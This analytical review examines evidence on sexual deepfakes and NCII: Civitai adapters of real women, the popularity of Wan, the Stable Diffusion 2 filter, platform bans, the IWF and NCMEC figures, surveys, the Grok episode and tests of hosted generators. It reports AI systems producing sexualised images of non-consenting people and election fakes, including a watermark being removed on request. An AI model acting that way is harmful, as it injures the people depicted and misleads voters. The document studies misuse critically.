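Across both families, 96% of the variants depicting real people depicted women, judging by their names. This is the study's firmest result, because the hand-labelled sample agrees with the top 100, and variants depicting women accounted for 98% of the downloads.

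The gap between 7% and 29% is less certain. Hawkins and colleagues think the release of Flux in August 2024 made convincing likenesses easier to produce, and uploads of celebrity variants jumped that month. But their percentages depend on whether uploaders named the underlying model in the title. The search by model name found 1,884 variants of real people on Civitai, while the celebrity tag had turned up 34,439. The download threshold explains some of that difference, but many uploaders evidently left the model's name out. Flux users may have been more likely to include it, because Flux was new and older adapters didn't work with it. The trend within Flux avoids this problem. The share of new Flux adapters on Civitai that depicted real people rose steadily after the release and reached 44% in December 2024.

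Not all of the people depicted were famous. Among the "Celebrity" variants, 1,165 had an Instagram tag and 504 had a YouTube tag. One person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, but the study gives no estimate of how many others had so few. Public sites are a poor place to look for models of private individuals. Someone who makes a model of a colleague has little reason to upload it, since hardly anyone else would want it.

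Paid requests show more directly what users want. Civitai let people offer a reward, on average between five and six dollars, to whoever made the model or picture they described. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025 and mostly for LoRA adapters. It confirmed that 323 sought the likeness of a real person, who in 289 cases was a woman. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, but as with the tags, the rules gave people a reason to be vague, and an adapter made for an innocent request can be used for other purposes.

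Civitai attached a notice to requests involving real people, allowing only non-sexual, non-commercial images, but the same study found that the notice was missing from 10 of the 24 openly sexual requests. In August 2024 the site banned requests for real people altogether, but Ghosh and colleagues still found some afterwards.

### Which video models people use

Kamachee and colleagues asked which open-weight video models people favour for sexual content. For each of their ten model families, they counted search results in three general and three sexual communities on Reddit, and did the same on Civitai and on a separate site that archives Civitai's models. They divided each family's share of the sexual results by its share of the ordinary ones. A ratio above 1 means the family appears more often in sexual material than its general popularity would predict. Alibaba's Wan 2.x stood out, though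 how much depends on what one counts. The last column, calculated from their figures, compares odds instead of shares.

| What they counted | Wan's share of ordinary results | Wan's share of sexual results | Ratio of shares | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions on Reddit | 15.8% | 40.1% | 2.54 | 3.6 |
| Variants on Civitai and the archive | 41.2% | 62.0% | 1.50 | 2.3 |
| Videos on Civitai | 90.6% | 94.1% | 1.04 | 1.6 |

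On Reddit, Wan seems especially popular with people making sexual videos, but on Civitai nearly everyone seems to have used it for videos of all kinds. The ratio of 1.04 somewhat understates the difference on Civitai, because Wan accounted for 90.6% of ordinary videos there and the ratio therefore couldn't exceed 1.10. Odds have no such limit, and they show that Wan was still used somewhat more for sexual content. There were 9.7 ordinary videos made with Wan for every ordinary video made with another model family, and 15.9 sexual videos made with Wan for every sexual video made with another family.

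The Reddit figure deserves less trust than the Civitai one. It counts posts that mention a model, not videos, and it depends on which six communities the researchers picked. A footnote in the paper gives Wan's Reddit ratio as 1.39 but doesn't explain why this differs from 2.54. For other models, the three measures conflict. Stable Video Diffusion scores 1.90 on Reddit but 0.89 among variants. HunyuanVideo scores below 1 on two measures and 1.48 on the third, and LTX-Video ranges from 0.04 to 2.33. Kamachee and colleagues say all four families are disproportionately used for sexual content, but only Wan is above 1 on every measure.

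Wan's dominance is enough to show that Alibaba's safeguards would affect the most sexual videos, whatever the ratio. But to support its larger claim that developers' choices shape misuse, the paper would need evidence that people choose less protected models over better protected ones. Wan's popularity and modest lean toward sexual use are weak evidence of that, especially since Alibaba says it filtered Wan's training data.

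The counts also cover all sexual content, including depictions of invented adults, and Kamachee and colleagues treat this broader category as a stand-in for NCII. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a later study, examined abusive material more directly. It collected 8,203 videos from a request board on a large anonymous forum, where people ask for sexual fakes and others make them. A commercial detector attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to HunyuanVideo. Of the still images it classified as wholly synthetic, it attributed 42.4% to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux. These attributions are uncertain, but they support the view that a few open-weight models account for much of the material made on such forums.

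### Stable Diffusion 1 and 2

A better test of developers' choices would compare two similar models, only one of them trained on filtered data. The closest case is Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI released in November 2022 after removing adult content from the training images. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for images tagged "nsfw", "nude" or "naked" and found at least 179,345 results for version 1 and its derivatives, against 128 for version 2. The true gap is probably larger than this 1,401-fold difference, because one search hit the site's display limit of 100,000.

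Most of that gap, though, need not come from the filter's effect on sexual images as such, because few people used version 2 for anything. The counts of variants make it possible to separate the two effects. Version 1 had 37,075 sexual variants on Civitai and version 2 had 186, a 199-fold difference. For each ordinary variant there were 0.49 sexual ones for version 1 and 0.20 for version 2. That implies roughly 75,700 ordinary variants of version 1 and 930 of version 2, so version 2 was about 81 times less popular even for ordinary purposes. The remaining factor is the difference in what people made:

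$$\frac{37{,}075}{186} \approx 199 \approx 81 \times \frac{0.49}{0.20}$$

Developers of variants were therefore about two and a half times less inclined towards sexual content when they worked with the filtered model. The difference is real, but much smaller than a reader might infer from the figure of 1,401.

The filter may also have caused some of the model's general unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote Reddit users who say that people abandoned version 2 because it couldn't produce sexual images. If so, the filter explains part of the factor of 81. But another user called the model "pretty poor for celebrities, artists, and NSFW content", and removing adult pictures would not obviously make it worse at imitating painters. Version 2 differed from version 1 in several ways, and the counts cannot separate their effects.

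People who avoided the filtered release, for whatever reason, could keep using version 1. So although few people made sexual images with the filtered release, it may have barely reduced the total number. The comparison does suggest that a filtered model is unlikely to become a popular base for sexual variants while an unfiltered model of similar quality is available. It also suggests why a developer might hesitate to filter a model after seeing a competitor's users stay with the older version.

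### After Civitai's ban

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The outlet, which had reported for some time on abusive uses of the site, expected the ban to make abusive material harder to produce, "at least temporarily".

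Users moved about 5,000 banned variants to Hugging Face, roughly 15% of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai five months earlier, so that effort alone left most of the variants behind. Hugging Face also prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, but Kamachee and colleagues report that it acted slowly and that some variants stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests.

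Other copies survived elsewhere. In the broadest study of this, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026, *Monet*) searched eight model-sharing sites up to the end of May 2026 and found 23,947 image-model variants advertised for purposes that the sites' own rules prohibit or restrict. This is not a count of abuse, because the rules cover copyrighted characters and sexualised poses as well as real people, and the researchers counted each version and each copy separately. About three-quarters of the variants were for sexual content. The total includes 1,105 variants labelled as showing minors in sexual contexts, without separating drawn characters from realistic ones.

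More than a third of these variants, 8,318, were on an archive site that lists models from elsewhere and publishes no content rules. Civitai had already removed 997 of them, or 12%, but people could still get them through the archive. Cui and colleagues found that almost all of the sexual variants shared by users of the anonymous forum in early 2026 were on an archive of this kind, and that 63% of the models shared through it had disappeared from their original host at least once. That rate is much higher than 12%, probably because the 12% covers every sort of rule-breaking variant, including many that Civitai still tolerates, while forum users wanted the kinds that it removes. Of the 1,451 sexual variants that forum users shared, 864 reproduced a particular person.

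The archive is only partly independent, because many of its files are hosted on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to 942 collections there, uploaded by 424 accounts. Most of the collections had no description or an empty one, which makes them hard for moderators to notice. Because Hugging Face hosts these files, it could remove much of this material by comparing uploads with a shared list of banned files, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

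They also describe a "mass migration" to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules. This was before the ban on real people, so that ban can't have caused it. "Migration" may also be the wrong word, because new uploads of such variants to Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. It seems more likely that a few people quickly copied many files to the archive while the makers stayed on Civitai.

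The later figures don't show whether the ban reduced the supply of models of real people or just moved it. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 variants for real people's likenesses on Civitai alone at the end of 2024, and Wang and colleagues later found only 935 on all eight sites, but the two studies used different methods. Hawkins and colleagues listed everything under a tag, whereas Wang and colleagues searched for 99 keywords such as "nudify", which would usually miss an adapter that carries only an actor's name.

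Forum records offer another rough comparison. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied a long-running discussion on the anonymous forum from June to November 2025 and found 156 adapter files of 141 female celebrities. At their December 2024 rate, Civitai's users uploaded that many celebrity variants every two days. If the forum had taken over Civitai's role, one would expect far more files there. But people also exchange files through private messages and short-lived links, which researchers cannot count. Medeiros and colleagues regard Civitai's policy as evidence that hosts can act effectively, but their data begin after the ban, so they cannot compare the forum's activity before and after it.

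The most pessimistic evidence comes from a study of forums that share finished images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked at the effect of two events in the spring of 2025. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which prohibits publishing NCII, and about a week later the best-known website for sexual deepfakes closed. The researchers followed three other forums week by week from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened without the two events, they used a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of activity in other kinds of pornography on the same forum:

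$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_j w_j x_{j,t}$$

Here $x_{j,t}$ is the activity in category $j$ in week $t$. The researchers set the weights $w_j$ so that the mixture closely tracked deepfake activity before the events. The estimated effect is the gap between actual deepfake activity and the prediction $\hat{y}_t$ after the events. On all three forums, deepfake activity stayed at or above the prediction, and the increases lasted.

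Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved instead of shrinking. It is easier to accept that it moved than that it didn't shrink. If the closed site had carried 100 posts a week and the three forums together 300, a lasting rise to 360 on the forums would still leave the total below the original 400. On one forum the rise began before either event. Video models were also improving quickly in those months, which would increase deepfake posts but not other pornography, so the synthetic control estimate of displacement would include growth caused by better technology. Because Civitai's ban fell in the same few weeks, the study can't isolate its effect.

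The evidence suggests that the ban ended easy browsing and open uploading on the most popular site, but that anyone who knows where to look can still get many of the existing files. That should put off casual users more than committed ones. But nobody has measured how many people gave up, so the share who go elsewhere, which the worked example depended on, is still unknown.

Payment firms could pressure Civitai because it sells credits to its users. Even so, the site turned to cryptocurrency after a mainstream processor withdrew, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note. Payment firms have much less influence over people who swap files for free.

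### Ordinary people on the request boards

Model-sharing sites mostly offer models of celebrities, but most targets on the request board that Cui and colleagues studied were not celebrities. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 sexual fakes there, of which 55.8% depicted non-celebrities. Of 16,876 requests for fakes, three-quarters were for non-celebrities. They counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity.

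The researchers present the 55.8% share of non-celebrities as a shift, since earlier research had put it at 4.7%. Much of the difference probably comes from where researchers looked, because the main site in the earlier work allowed only celebrities as targets. The 55.8% figure is also uncertain. The software that sorted the faces was right on 88 of 100 test images, and it classed anyone it didn't recognise as a non-celebrity. That group could include minor performers and even invented people, since the researchers treated every AI-made sexual image on the board as a picture of a real person. The requests are better evidence, because people typically attach a photograph of the person they want shown. Even if the software misclassified many faces, ordinary people would still make up a large part of the demand.

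Civitai's ban on sharing likenesses protects public figures better than private individuals. A LoRA adapter of a film star is worth sharing because thousands of people recognise the face. Newer image and video tools can work from a single photograph, so someone who targets a classmate may never need to download an adapter of that classmate. The detector's results fit this account. SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model with many celebrity adapters, accounted for 36.4% of the celebrity images but only 18.2% of the others.

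The board also provides some support for the argument about friction, because thousands of people there asked a stranger to make the fake for them even though free models and guides were available to everyone. Cui and colleagues could match only 22.6% of the requests to an answer. The share answered is probably higher, because their face-matching software will have missed some replies, but it seems many people who want NCII lack the skill or patience to make it with a local model.

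A few people do much to lower that barrier for the rest. Cui and colleagues identified 61 named users who had each posted at least five fakes and who together produced about a fifth of the total. Seventeen of them also gave technical advice. Nine in ten posts on the board are anonymous, so it is impossible to tell how many people made the other four-fifths. Medeiros and colleagues linked users who taught others to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer began making fakes. They suggest that sites could identify these teachers and act against them. That might work on Reddit, where accounts persist, but would be difficult on a forum where most people post anonymously. Neither study can account for people who follow a guide at home and post nothing, which is presumably what someone with a private motive would prefer.

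People who can't run a model themselves can pay for a nudification tool instead. Medeiros and colleagues found links to 54 such commercial tools in six Reddit communities, often in posts promoting them. Technical help was concentrated on the anonymous forum, where users mentioned one model 1,049 times, compared with 18 times on Reddit. Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as six cents an image, so the cost of a graphics card no longer matters to many buyers.

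Some of these services probably run on open-weight models, though outsiders can rarely tell which model a website uses. Wang and colleagues found that two companies that run image models on their servers for other businesses offered 3,930 of the variants in the study, most of them originally from Civitai or the archive. The companies do not disclose how often customers use each variant, so the scale of use is unknown. Because the models run on their servers, the companies can still check requests and withdraw variants. The researchers also found 1,102 software projects on GitHub that used such variants. Only 15 served plainly harmful purposes, and many of the others were general tools for making images or training models.

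## What counts of abusive images and surveys of people show

Download figures and forum posts measure supply and interest. Hotlines, the organisations that take reports of abusive images, count the images themselves, and surveys record whether people say they have made such images or appeared in them. The counts and surveys both point to a serious problem that is probably growing, but they reveal little about the software used to make the images.

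### Still images and videos at the Internet Watch Foundation

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation, monitors child sexual abuse material worldwide and assesses it against UK law. In October 2026 the IWF warned that it had found more AI-generated images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the figures as 6,310 for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

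Those figures must leave out videos, because the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the 2025 total for images and videos together at 8,029. News reports did not make this distinction clear. For instance, bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* reported that AI-generated "material" had already passed the total for 2025. That is true of still images, but the half-year figure does not show whether it is true of videos.

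The 40% rise also follows an apparent drop in still images in 2025. The 8,029 items that year were 14% more than the year before, which implies about 7,040 in 2024. According to the IWF's 2026 report on AI-CSAM, only 13 of the 2024 items were videos, compared with 3,443 in 2025. Still images therefore seem to have fallen from about 7,030 to about 4,500. At the pace of early 2026, the year would end with about 12,600, well above 2024, so the longer trend is still upward. Makers may have switched to video in 2025, or analysts may just have found fewer large collections that year.

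The growth in video is harder to explain by chance. The IWF's analysts placed 65% of the AI-generated videos in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw. Open-weight video models matured in the same year and could plausibly have contributed to the growth, but hosted video services were improving too.

A hotline can count only the images its analysts see, so its figures leave out any that stay on their maker's computer. A hotline that searches harder will also find more images even if nobody makes more. The number of images is also not the number of children, and the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* cautions that some children may appear repeatedly in its data.

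Report Remove, a service the IWF runs with the charity Childline, comes closer to counting children. It lets under-18s in the UK report nude or sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software. By the end of June, IWF analysts had confirmed illegal material in 268 reports involving suspected fakes, according to the child-safeguarding site ESCB. These numbers are small for a whole country, but they leave out children who don't discover the image, don't know about the service or aren't willing to use it. Better publicity for the service would also increase the number of reports.

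### The American total of 1.5 million

American technology companies must by law report suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, which is run by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC logged 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the increase from 2024 to 2025 has nothing to do with images that people made, so it doesn't show that people made at least twenty times as much AI-CSAM in 2025.

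| Reports to NCMEC in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| All reports involving generative AI | 1.5 million |
| From Amazon, about suspected abuse material in AI training data | 1.1 million |
| From other reporters, about abuse material in AI training data | over 12,000 |
| Users trying to generate AI-CSAM by uploading a file | over 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-CSAM | over 7,000 |

Amazon scanned the pictures it had gathered for training its models. It compared each file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with those of known abuse images and reported the matches. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society had puzzled over the sudden surge in 2025 and later learned that all of Amazon's reports concerned known material. The children in these pictures are real victims, and no AI model made the images. Some matches may be wrong. Amazon describes 1,120,171 of its reports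 for 2025 as "suspected" material and lists only 26,500 reports of confirmed material.

The reports were of little use to investigators because Amazon supplied no information that could identify an offender or a victim. The head of the CyberTipline called the company's volume "really an outlier" in an interview quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). The findings still matter for model developers, because a model trained on abuse images may learn to produce more, and Amazon's scan suggests how easily such images can end up in a large training set. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that researchers have also found pornography, non-consensual intimate images or known child abuse images in several widely used public datasets.

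The confusion began with a box marked "Generative AI" on the form companies use to report to the CyberTipline. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* explains that companies interpret the box differently. One may tick it for a new AI-made image, another for an old photograph in a training set and a third for a written prompt with no image. Companies also have strong reasons to over-report, because missing something can bring criminal penalties and public disgrace.

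Excluding Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain, six times the total for 2024. NCMEC's count still includes chats and other activity with some connection to generative AI. The 7,000 reports of people generating or possessing AI-CSAM are the most direct evidence and make up about 0.5% of the headline total. The 30,000 attempted generations are also serious, though companies may have blocked the attempts they reported.

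These last two categories probably also miss most local use, which generates no report unless the user later shares the result or someone else tells NCMEC. The CyberTipline therefore mainly covers hosted services and online platforms, and companies that monitor their users carefully will tend to look worse in it than companies that don't.

### Asking people what they have done

Surveys can in principle reach people whom no company or hotline would notice. *Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries* (2024), by Henry, Beard and Berryessa, reports on a survey of more than 16,000 people. Of these, 2.2% reported that someone had victimised them with such imagery, and 1.8% admitted doing this to someone else.

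In a newer survey of over 7,000 people in Australia, the UK and the US, a higher share, 3.2%, admitted creating, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes (Hedrih 2026, *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*). Men, younger adults, non-white respondents and people with a disability were more likely to admit it. Eighteen percent had deliberately viewed such images, most often out of curiosity.

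The gap between 1.8% and 3.2% may not reflect rapid growth, because the surveys covered different countries and small differences in wording matter a great deal when so few people say yes. If both samples were random, chance would account for only about 0.2 percentage points either way in the larger survey and 0.4 in the smaller, too little to explain the gap. The 3.2% includes people who only passed an image on or threatened to, and who may never have used an image model. Researchers' definitions can also include images made without AI. Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, count any image or video of another person that someone has altered "in a nude or sexual way", which would cover a fake made by hand in Photoshop.

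Rare behaviour is also difficult to measure because a few wrong answers can swamp the right ones. Let $p$ be the true share of people who have done something, $h$ the share of those people who hide it, and $e$ the share of everyone else who say yes by mistake or as a joke. The survey then records

$$\text{observed share} = p(1 - h) + (1 - p)e$$

Suppose 1% of people have engaged in the behaviour, all of them admit it, and 1% of everyone else ticks the wrong box. About 2% of respondents will say yes, and about half of those will have done nothing. The survey would also find about 2% if the true share were 3%, half of those people hid it, and 0.5% of everyone else answered wrongly. A result near 2% is therefore good evidence that the behaviour is uncommon but not extremely rare, though it is poor evidence for any more exact figure.

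The same problem is relevant to an odd result from the ten-country survey. According to a summary by the campaign group Culture Reframed, men were more likely than women to make or view sexual deepfakes, and also to report that they had been victims. Yet 96% of the adapters for real people that Hawkins and colleagues labelled depicted women. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation of eleven deepfake websites, which found material depicting 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women.

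Both results could be right, because one counts images and the other counts people. A survey counts a man threatened with a single fake the same as an actress of whom strangers have made ten thousand. Careless answers could also explain some of the difference, if men give more of them. The survey suggests that some men are targets, but it doesn't show that men suffer as much of this abuse as women do.

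Victims also have to know about a fake before they can report it. Cui and colleagues found that fakes of one celebrity appeared in 38 threads on the request board they studied, while fakes of non-celebrities rarely spread beyond their original thread. A woman whose colleague requested a fake there may never find out. Victim surveys probably miss many such cases, and they miss nearly all cases where the maker works alone and tells nobody.

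Victims who do find out can suffer lasting harm. Ding and colleagues describe a chilling effect in which victims withdraw from online spaces for fear of harassment. This complicates the free-expression argument for unrestricted models, which let some people express themselves more freely while driving others out of public conversation.

Since 2023, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported that students used nudification tools to make sexual images of classmates, according to Medeiros and colleagues. Those incidents involved at least 600 victims, more than 60 of them in a single North American case. These figures cover only known cases, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

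In a Savanta poll published with the IWF's March 2026 findings, 82% of UK adults said the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. But safety is hard to oppose, and the figure doesn't show how many of them would accept a compulsory filter on their own computer.

### The Grok episode

The percentages of people who admit to making or sharing deepfakes cover every kind of tool. But in the winter of 2025 to 2026, millions of sexualised images are known to have come from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, rather than from a local model. Grok has a public account on the social network X. Users could ask the account to alter someone's photo, and it would post the result publicly. Ding and colleagues class Grok's image model as closed, meaning that outsiders can't download its weights.

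In late December users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photos, put them in bikinis or change their poses. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, traced the surge in demand to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. There are two main estimates of how many of these images were sexualised.

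| | Conger and colleagues, for the *New York Times* | Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images analysed | 525,000, sorted by two AI models, with some checked by hand | random sample of 20,000, sorted with help from AI |
| What they counted | sexualised images of women | sexualised images of men, women and children, including people in underwear or swimwear |
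| Share of images | at least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The two extra days explain little of the gap, because the campaign group's estimate is based on a total of 4.6 million images, only 0.2 million more than the newspaper's. At least a million of the difference must come from whom each group counted and how each defined "sexualised". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 images in the sample qualified, and with a sample that large, sampling error would shift the estimate of sexualised images by only about 30,000. Sampling error matters more for the estimate of sexualised images of children, because the group found only 101 in the sample and scaled them up to about 23,000. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000.

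Neither total is a count of NCII. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that the campaign group did not look at the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some users will have altered pictures of themselves or of people who don't exist. Others may have started with a photo of someone already in swimwear. But many of the women were plainly real and had not consented, and some replied to the posts demanding that X delete them.

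Even by the lower estimate, Grok posted far more sexualised images than researchers have found on any forum. It posted 200,000 of women a day, about 340 times the roughly 590 sexual fakes a day that Cui and colleagues found on the request board. Conger and colleagues make a similar comparison with the best-known deepfake website, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The forum and website material was usually far more explicit, though, and it would be a mistake to treat a bikini edit and a pornographic video as equally harmful.

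The episode is the best evidence that opponents of restricting local models have. People made the largest burst of sexualised images yet measured without open weights, a graphics card or technical skill. A law aimed only at downloadable models would have done nothing to prevent it. The episode also suggests that a convenient tool with a huge audience matters more than the most capable or least restricted one.

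Supporters of restriction can draw the opposite lesson from how the surge ended. On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to users who paid for certain features, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it announced that the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. These measures had gaps, since Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and its separate app and website still produced sexual content in private. But regulators knew whom to investigate, and within days the company could change what millions of people were able to do, which nobody could have done with a local model.

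During the surge, output rose fourteenfold in nine days, far too quickly for the number of people determined to abuse someone to have risen as much. Many users were apparently joining in with something that had become easy, visible and, to them, funny. Even modest friction should deter casual misusers like these. The published figures do not show what share of them moved to other tools after X's restrictions.

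### Six hosted generators, tested twice

Grok might be an exception among hosted services. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested six hosted image generators in the spring of 2026 and again in October, before the US midterm elections. The tests requested fake election pictures, not sexual images, so the results bear only indirectly on NCII. But they show how steadily large companies maintain safeguards when outsiders can't alter the model.

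All six services produced convincing fakes in the spring, including a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box and a government memo about ineligible voters. In October, only OpenAI had clearly improved. Ahmed (2026) found in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that ChatGPT now answered such requests with cartoons. Google's Gemini had dropped its visible watermark. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), Gemini's pictures had also become more realistic but still carried an invisible watermark, and the other three services had changed little.

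The title of the centre's own account, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026), overstates these results, since one service got better, two got worse and three stayed about the same. The Meta AI result may not reflect a decision by the company. Such systems can respond differently to the same prompt, so one refusal and one success are weak evidence of a change in policy.

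In the first round, the fast version of ChatGPT removed a "fictional" watermark from a fake memo on request, while the slower version refused. OpenAI had fixed this by October, but nobody could make such a fix to every copy of an open-weight model.

When the testers asked Runway for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, it produced the scene with ordinary mail instead of ballots. They then gave the picture to Gemini, which replaced the mail with ballots. One company's safeguard can therefore fail because a competitor lacks it, which is also the usual complaint about safeguards in open-weight models. Hosting a model lets a company enforce safeguards, but the company and its competitors still have to do so.

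These services can also produce sexual images. Ding and colleagues cite a *WIRED* investigation which found that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to alter photos so that women appeared in bikinis.

### How much comes from local models

No published count divides abusive images among local models, nudification tools and hosted services. Each available source overrepresents whichever kind was easiest to find. Suppose local models and hosted services each produced 100,000 abusive images, and researchers found 2% of the local ones and 20% of the hosted ones. They would have 2,000 local images and 20,000 hosted ones, and local models would seem responsible for 9% of the total when their true share was half. Grok's images were exceptionally easy to count because Grok posted them in public. A study of a technical forum would instead overstate the share from local models.

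The best direct evidence that people used open-weight models comes from a commercial detector. Cui and colleagues used it on the request board's videos, and it attributed two-thirds of them to Wan. But a detector can at most identify the model, not the computer it ran on. A picture made with Stable Diffusion might come from a home computer or a nudification website, and companies also sell access to Wan on their own servers. The board's users shared links to nudification sites as well as to Grok and Meta AI.

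The researchers also had to leave out the 2,363 images in which someone had digitally removed a person's clothes from a real photo, because detectors often mistake such images for real photographs. Nudification tools typically produce images like these, so the attribution figures are least informative about the kind of image that students make of their classmates.

Commercial nudification tools have a large audience. Medeiros and colleagues cite investigations that found over 100 of them in Apple's and Google's app stores, and report that such tools have reached millions of users. Many may depend on open-weight models, but the trade is older than those models. Ding and colleagues note that an undressing app had more than 95,000 active users in 2019, three years before the release of Stable Diffusion. Its developer had trained it only on pictures of women, so it could not produce images of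 men. Open-weight models have probably made such businesses cheaper to run and their output more convincing, but people would still make some abusive images without them.

Open-weight models seem likely to account for a larger share of the worst material than of sexualised images in general, though the IWF's published totals include no percentage. The IWF's 2026 report describes people training and fine-tuning models on photographs of real abuse to make AI-CSAM. That normally requires access to a model's weights, and no company that scans its users' uploads would knowingly permit it. Hosted services can produce most of the milder images, as Grok did with bikini edits, because millions of people can use them at once.

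Police records could narrow the uncertainty. When officers seize a computer, they can often see which models and adapters are on it, or whether its owner had been using a website. A published tally of these findings would cover only people who were caught, but it would include images that were never shared.

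## What people gain from unrestricted local models, and what restrictions cost them

Lawful users of local models leave even less evidence than abusers, because nobody reports them to a hotline or searches their computers. The case for openness therefore relies on forum posts, accounts from artists and researchers, and tests of how often hosted services and filters block harmless pictures. The tests are the strongest evidence, but they measure the drawbacks of restrictions and only indirectly the benefits of local models.

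### Reasons for running a model at home

The best study of why people run models locally is about text models. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community for people who run open-weight models themselves. Privacy was a common reason. One member used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' information off other companies' servers. Others complained that companies had changed hosted models without notice and broken software that relied on them. Some sold customised models to businesses or installed them on clients' premises.

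Cost mattered too. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens (fragments of words) at home took 20 dollars of electricity, excluding the price of the computer, compared with 400 dollars through the cheapest hosted service. Another estimated that an Apple M4 machine would have to run constantly at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared with OpenAI's prices. Local models are therefore cheap mainly for people who already own suitable hardware or use it very heavily.

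Members also resented companies' filters, and one compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used less restricted models for horror stories and erotic role-play, which some defended, without evidence, as safer than ordinary pornography. Lee and colleagues show that people give these reasons, but not how common each one is, because they chose heavily discussed posts and a single researcher coded them. Members also gave reasons to stay with hosted services, including that local models were difficult to install and weaker.

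Local image models also appeal to people who want control over style. The designers of Atelier, an art tool described in *Protosampling* (2026), chose local models partly so that users could mix styles at different strengths, such as realism at 30% and a dream-like look at 80%. *From Creation to Curriculum* (2024), on generative AI in arts universities, also argues that hosted services lack the range of controls in open software built around Stable Diffusion. These are informed opinions from people who build or teach with such tools, and they are weaker evidence than a comparison of what artists can make with local and hosted tools.

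Most users seem to manage without that control. In a survey in *Exploring the Impact of AI-generated Image Tools on Professional and Non-professional Users* (2024), 25% of the professionals who made AI images had used Stable Diffusion, while 69% had used the hosted service Midjourney. Among non-professionals, the figures were 30% and 49%. Some of the Stable Diffusion users probably used it through a website, so the share running it at home would be lower. Most participants in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) strongly disliked generative AI and avoided it. Local models may matter a great deal to the artists who use them, but these findings don't support the claim that artists in general are demanding access.

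### Erotic art and companies' rules

Artists who work with the body run into hosted services' rules more often than most. For *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), researchers gave 13 queer artists in the United States access to DALL-E 3 for five weeks. The service rejected 401 of their 2,092 attempts, or 19%. "Erotic", "body" and "female" were among the words most associated with rejection, while "male" was associated with acceptance. One artist had to enter the same prompt three times to get a sphinx in the style of the painter Gustave Moreau.

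The 19% is not an error rate, because many of the artists were deliberately trying to break the model and most attempts used a prompt that someone entered more than once. The difference between "female" and "male" is more informative, because it matches what the artists reported and what other researchers have measured in image filters.

Some of the artists also preferred the stranger, rougher pictures that older models made, but OpenAI had stopped supporting its web interface for DALL-E 2. Someone with a local copy of an old model can keep using it as long as they have a computer that runs it. This helps artists whose work depends on one model's quirks, and a hosted service's promises about its content rules would not replace it.

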